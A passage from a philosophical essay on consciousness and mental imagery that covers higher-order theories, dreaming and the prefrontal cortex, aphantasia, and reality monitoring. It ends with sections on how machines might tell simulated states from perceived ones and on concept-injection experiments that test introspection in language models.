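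Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, look for cases that come closer to a thought whose target is missing. In a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, people have vivid hallucinations after damage to the primary visual cortex. If conscious vision depends on sensory activity in that area, as Block is inclined to think, these people have the experience without the sensory state. But other visual areas may survive the damage, and one that specializes in color is active when people with the ordinary syndrome hallucinate colors. The rare cases therefore challenge Block's view of the brain more than they prove that there are thoughts without targets.

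Lau and Brown also describe experiments that compared gratings at attended and unattended places. The researchers gave the unattended gratings more contrast so that people could detect both equally well. People still said more often that they saw a grating at the unattended place, including when none was there. The sensory signal was no better there, so it doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps people were just more willing to say yes, but the effect remained when they were told after each trial whether they had been right.

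Ana's dreams are probably not examples of thoughts without a target. Decoders trained on brain activity during waking sight can partly identify what sleepers dream of, so a dreaming brain has some of the visual states it has when awake.

### Dreams and the prefrontal cortex

If higher-order thoughts make dreams conscious, sleepers must have such thoughts. The philosopher Miguel Ángel Sebastián argues in *Not a HOT Dream* that they mostly don't.

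Rosenthal relies on an experiment that Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham published in 2006. They briefly showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a mask, a second shape that makes the first harder to see. People said which shape they had been shown, and whether they had seen it or were guessing. They identified the shape equally well at two different delays between shape and mask, but more often said they had seen it when the delay was longer. The longer delay also produced more activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), an area toward the front of the brain involved in working memory and deliberate control. Rosenthal wrote in 2008 that it was reasonable to explore identifying this activity with higher-order thoughts.

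But the dlPFC is much less active in REM sleep than in waking life. So the following claims conflict.

- Conscious vision requires higher-order thoughts.
- Higher-order thoughts about vision require activity in the dlPFC.
- People have conscious visual dreams while the dlPFC is largely inactive.

Sebastián rejects the first claim. In *Sweet dreams are made of this?*, Weisberg (2014) replies that dream data are notoriously hard to interpret, that the sleeping brain is still active enough to support higher-order thoughts, and that the higher-order theory needn't say where in the brain these thoughts occur.

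On the second point, Weisberg suggests that the remaining activity could support a few higher-order thoughts, and that dreams may be much sparser than waking experience. People might fill in the detail when they remember their dreams. Sebastián, in *I Cannot Tell You (Everything) About My Dreams*, objects that higher-order theorists already say waking experience is sparse, so dreams would have to be dramatically sparser still. The theorists use this sparseness to explain why people who glimpse twelve letters report seeing them all but can name only some.

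This objection assumes that activity in the dlPFC rises and falls with the amount of conscious detail. Sebastián himself links its low activity in sleep to the loss of self-reflection and deliberate control. If that loss explains most of the reduction, the reduction is little evidence of how many thoughts sleepers have about what they seem to see. Schwitzgebel also suggests that dreamed objects can lack a definite color, which implies that some dreams may well be sparse in detail.

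Ivanowich (2014), in *The DLPFC is not a NCHOT*, develops the third point by questioning whether higher-order thoughts occur in the dlPFC. The activity that Lau and Passingham found might instead reflect people's confidence about which shape they had been shown. Sebastián replies that people identified the shapes equally well at both delays, so the judgment should have been equally hard. He also finds it implausible that the brain has a second area for higher-order thoughts that works only in sleep, since dreams have no known function that would require one. But a single area could serve waking and sleep if Lau and Passingham's comparison missed it. Weisberg is right that the theory survives a change of location, but it becomes hard to test if its defenders make such a change whenever the evidence is unfavorable.

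A defender could also deny that ordinary dreams are conscious. Sebastián says that Rosenthal has suggested something like this in conversation. On this view, Ana's dream would consist of unconscious states, and on waking she would have a higher-order thought about her memory of them. This resembles Dennett's cassette theory, except that red* could have been present throughout the dream. Lucid dreams could be an exception, since preliminary studies suggest that the dlPFC becomes more active during them.

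Sebastián thinks that counting lucid dreams as conscious and ordinary ones as unconscious is a desperate move. He cites a sleeper whose eyes moved up and down before he woke and reported climbing ladders. This is good evidence that the sleeper had visual states, but unconscious vision might also guide the eyes. The better reason to think that ordinary dreams are conscious is that little besides lucidity distinguishes them from lucid dreams. For example, a man who dreamed of practicing a tracking task without realizing that he was asleep moved his eyes as smoothly as the lucid dreamers did.

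### Whether aphantasia is unconscious imagery

When people with aphantasia try to picture a tomato, they may form no image, or they may form one without being aware of it. The title of a 2025 article by Matthias Michel, Jorge Morales, Block and Lau, "Aphantasia as Imagery Blindsight", refers to blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they deny seeing. Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020), in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, say that recent research favors the view that the imagery is absent. People with aphantasia in their survey also reported less imagery in other senses and less vivid memories, but someone with unconscious images would presumably report the same things.

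Brain recordings don't depend on what people say about their imagery. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* compared people with strong and weak imagery as they remembered pictures for a short time. Activity in early visual cortex allowed equally good reconstructions of the remembered pictures in both groups, and better reconstructions went with more precise memories. So the visual system can hold detailed information about an absent picture without producing a reported image. But remembering a picture may not require imagining it, so the people with weak imagery may not have had unconscious images either.

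Chang and colleagues came closer to testing imagery in 2025, when they asked people with aphantasia to try to imagine patterns. They could use activity in the primary visual cortex to decode which pattern a person was trying to imagine. But decoders trained on activity from seeing patterns did not work on these attempts, although they did work on imagined patterns in people with ordinary imagery. By the shared-code rule, this is evidence against borrowing. Trying to imagine a pattern seems to produce activity specific to that pattern in the visual cortex, but not the state that seeing it produces. Again, though, the signal could have been too weak to show a match.

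The rivalry experiments support the same conclusion, because the size of the bias distinguishes people who report no imagery from others. If they had ordinary images and were merely unaware of them, we would expect the usual bias. Aphantasia is therefore better evidence for unconscious visual information than for unconscious images with red*.

The question also matters for a dispute about how much people experience. In some memory tests, people see an array, and after it vanishes a cue indicates which item to report. One explanation is that they succeed by consulting an internal image. People with aphantasia do as well as others on comparable tests. D'Aloisio-Montilla infers that the explanation is wrong and that people experience more than they can report. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, critics found that the two kinds of experiment he combined differ too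 much to support this. The inference would also fail if people could succeed by using an unconscious image.

### Telling images from the world

People with ordinary imagery must instead avoid mistaking an image for something they see. Reality monitoring is the process by which a system distinguishes states caused by the world from those it produced itself. Hume thought that people take vivid appearances to be real and faint ones to be imaginary. *Imagery* points out that vividness can't be the only criterion, because people can vividly imagine impossible things. They can also often move an image at will, which they can't do with a real object.

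People can easily mistake perception for imagery, as C. W. Perky showed in 1910. She asked participants to imagine objects, including a tomato and a banana, while they looked at a screen, and secretly projected faint pictures of the objects onto it. As *The Generative Adversarial Brain* describes, participants took the pictures for their own imagery. Some were surprised that the banana they were "imagining" stood on end, so the projected picture had clearly affected their experience.

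Ana could tell her images from what she sees in at least two ways. She could discount the part of the signal that is explained by her intention to imagine something. Or she could ignore the source and judge by the signal's strength, since images are usually weaker than percepts. In an invented example, she calls a tomato real if the signal reaches 10.

| | Signal from the world | Signal from imagery | Total | Judging by strength | Discounting imagery |
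|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint tomato, no imagery | 5 | 0 | 5 | Not real | Not real |
| Ordinary imagery, no tomato | 0 | 6 | 6 | Not real | Not real |
| Faint tomato and ordinary imagery | 5 | 6 | 11 | Real | Not real |
| Very strong imagery, no tomato | 0 | 11 | 11 | Real | Not real |

The accounts differ on the last two rows. If Ana judges by strength, imagining a tomato should make her more likely to say that she sees one. If she discounts her imagery, imagining a tomato should make no difference, or make her less likely to say so if she discounts too much.

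Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested these accounts with a single critical trial per participant, because over many trials people quickly learn that real stimuli may appear. Their results favored the signal-strength account. Imagined and perceived signals mixed, and people judged the combined signal to be real when its strength crossed a threshold, so a strong enough image could seem real.

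*Imagery adds stimulus-specific sensory evidence to perceptual detection* found that imagining a grating counts as evidence for a similar grating, not for just any pattern, as borrowing would predict. The paper also notes that imagery made people less likely to report a stimulus in earlier experiments, and that this may have depended on historical context. Perhaps Perky's participants had less reason than people today to suspect a hidden projector. The strength account could also explain her result if the pictures were so faint that picture and image together stayed below the threshold.

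In 2025 Dijkstra and others scanned 26 people who were looking for faint patterns in visual noise while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. A real pattern appeared on half of the trials. The fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, helps people recognize what they see. The more active it was, the more likely people were to say that a pattern was real, even when there was none. Activity in the anterior insula varied with their yes-or-no answers. So the fusiform gyrus may represent the strength of the signal, while the anterior insula may apply the threshold for judging it real.

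People don't seem to notice when they fail to tell imagination from perception. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked people how confident they were in their answers, and the ratings did not separate imagined signals from real ones.

*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* considers whether, in addition to strength, the brain could check for activity in parts of the visual system that imagination doesn't use. If Ana imagines a couch to work out whether it will fit through a door, she can picture its shape without its color, and the missing color would reveal that the couch is imaginary. But people sometimes imagine colors and other fine details, so this cue would fail in the cases where an image most resembles seeing.

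### Reality monitoring as a theory of consciousness

Lau proposes that reality monitoring is part of what makes a state conscious. On his theory, a higher-order system classifies activity in the sensory areas as either reflecting the world or being only noise. If it classifies the activity as reflecting the world, it marks the sensory state as real, which makes the state conscious and lets the rest of the mind rely on it.

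The mark points to the sensory state without describing it, so it doesn't have to contain the thought "I am seeing red". The redness comes from the state's place in a quality space. For Lau, consciously seeing red involves implicitly knowing how similar that state is to the others one could be in. Ana's states when she sees a tomato and when she imagines one could then have the same place in the space but different marks. This fits the suggestion that a mental image's lack of force is not a difference in color.

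The theory also differs from Rosenthal's in cases where there is no sensory state to target. A thought that one is seeing red has the same content whether or not there is a sensory state, but a pointer with nothing to point to doesn't specify a color. Sebastián finds it unclear what such a case would be like. It seems natural to say that it would have no particular quality, which would keep experienced qualities tied to sensory states. But Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that a pointer alone is enough to make Ana aware of her state.

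Ordinary mental images are a more immediate problem for Lau's theory. If a state were conscious only when marked "real", Ana's image of a tomato would be unconscious unless she mistook it for a tomato. The theory therefore needs at least three categories. A state marked as coming from the world would be conscious and feel real, one marked as her own product would be conscious and feel unreal, and one marked as noise would be unconscious. But if states marked as her own product are also conscious, then judging a state to be real is not what makes it conscious. The theory still has to explain why she experiences those states and not the ones marked as noise.

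On Lau's account, dreams seem real because the monitor makes mistakes during sleep. He suggests that sensory activity is stronger in REM sleep than in other sleep while the threshold stays the same. For example, if the threshold is 10 and random activity follows a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, the activity crosses the threshold about 2 percent of the time. If the average rises to 7, it crosses about 16 percent of the time.

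Sebastián replies that Lau still has to explain why lower dlPFC activity in sleep would make the system accept noise as real. In the masking experiment, higher dlPFC activity was associated with people saying that they had seen the shape.

Lucid dreams show that reality monitoring happens at more than one level. When Ana realizes that she is dreaming, the tomato may look as real as before. Dijkstra and colleagues describe this as a perceptual experience that feels real together with a cognitive insight that it isn't. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome often have the same combination of experience and insight. Lau's mark has to belong to the perceptual level, because knowing that the tomato is unreal doesn't turn the experience into imagery.

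### Labels and judgments in machines

An engineer could easily program a world model such as DreamerV3 to label every state from its predictor "simulated". The label would nearly always be right, but attaching it would involve no judgment about the state.

A learned judgment would have to use features of the states themselves. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* compares reality monitoring to a method in which one network produces imitations of real data while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell the two apart. Lau draws on the same method. We can work out how well a discriminator would do in the earlier invented example with three color codes.

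| Code | Probability if the camera is on | Probability if the state is simulated | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 0.6 | Camera |
| Orange | 0.1 | 0.2 | Simulated |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.2 | Simulated |

If both sources are equally common, the best guesses are right for 80 percent of camera states and 40 percent of simulated ones, or 60 percent overall. If further training made the predictor's probabilities match the encoder's, the discriminator's accuracy would fall to chance, 50 percent. So the more closely a system's simulated states match its perceptual ones, the harder it is to tell from the states alone where they came from. The system would need another cue, such as the strength of the signal or a memory of having started the simulation. People's mental images may be easier to recognize as imagined partly because they are imperfect copies of percepts.

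An engineer could test whether a system relies on a label or a judgment by making the two disagree. If it treats a simulated tomato as real whenever someone changes the label, it relies on the label. If it ignores the label but treats an unusually strong simulation as real, it relies on a judgment and makes the mistake that Dijkstra and Fleming found in people. The verdict also has to affect what the system does. An engineer could use a discriminator attached from outside to identify simulated states, but the system itself would still be unable to distinguish them.

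A system that passed these tests might still lack higher-order thoughts. Rosenthal's theory requires a system to represent *itself* as being in a state, and a system can sort states by their source without doing so. Lau's theory requires less, so a learned monitor that marks sensory states for use elsewhere in the system would come much closer to meeting it.

### Asking language models about their own states

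Language models can produce sentences about themselves, but they could have learned such sentences from human writing. Experimenters therefore need to change a model's internal states and check whether its reports change accordingly. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

1. Record the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters.
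2. Tell the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its activity, and ask whether it notices one.
3. On some trials, add the pattern to the model's activity while it answers. On the others, add nothing.

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept, though only on about 20 percent of trials even with the best settings. It did so before the injected pattern had affected any words that could have revealed the concept, so it was not inferring the answer from its own text, the way a person might realize she is angry by hearing herself shout.

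Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to reality monitoring. He injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence, and the model could sometimes repeat the sentence and also report the concept as a thought, keeping the text separate from the injected concept. He also tested whether models could control their internal states by asking them to copy a sentence while thinking about something else, such as aquariums. The internal pattern for aquariums was stronger when he told them to think about aquariums than when he told them not to.

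These results are good evidence that some of the models' reports depend on their internal states, but they don't show that the models have higher-order thoughts in Rosenthal's sense. One part of the network might detect unusual activity while another names the most active concept. Lindsey cautions that it isn't obvious how philosophers' definitions of introspection apply to the mechanisms in these models.

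*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later investigation of the same ability, counts an answer as a success only if the model reports noticing an injected thought before, or together with, naming the concept. This keeps a model from getting credit for simply mentioning the right word. But a model that answers that it has no thoughts, and so can't detect any, also fails, even if its internal activity registered the change. The score therefore partly measures how readily a model describes itself in the prompt's terms.

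The experiments also don't test mental qualities. A pattern for "red" taken from text may carry the concept of red without any code for seeing it. Researchers could test this more directly with a model that takes in images. They would show it a faint red patch on some trials, and on others a gray patch while adding the model's own code for seen red at various strengths. Each time, they would ask whether it was seeing red or only thinking of it. If its answer on the gray trials changed to "seeing" once the added code was strong enough, that would be the same mistake people make when a mental image crosses the threshold and they take it for perception. To rule out a learned habit of speech, researchers could also train the model to press a button only for actual red patches, then check whether the same strength of added code made it press.
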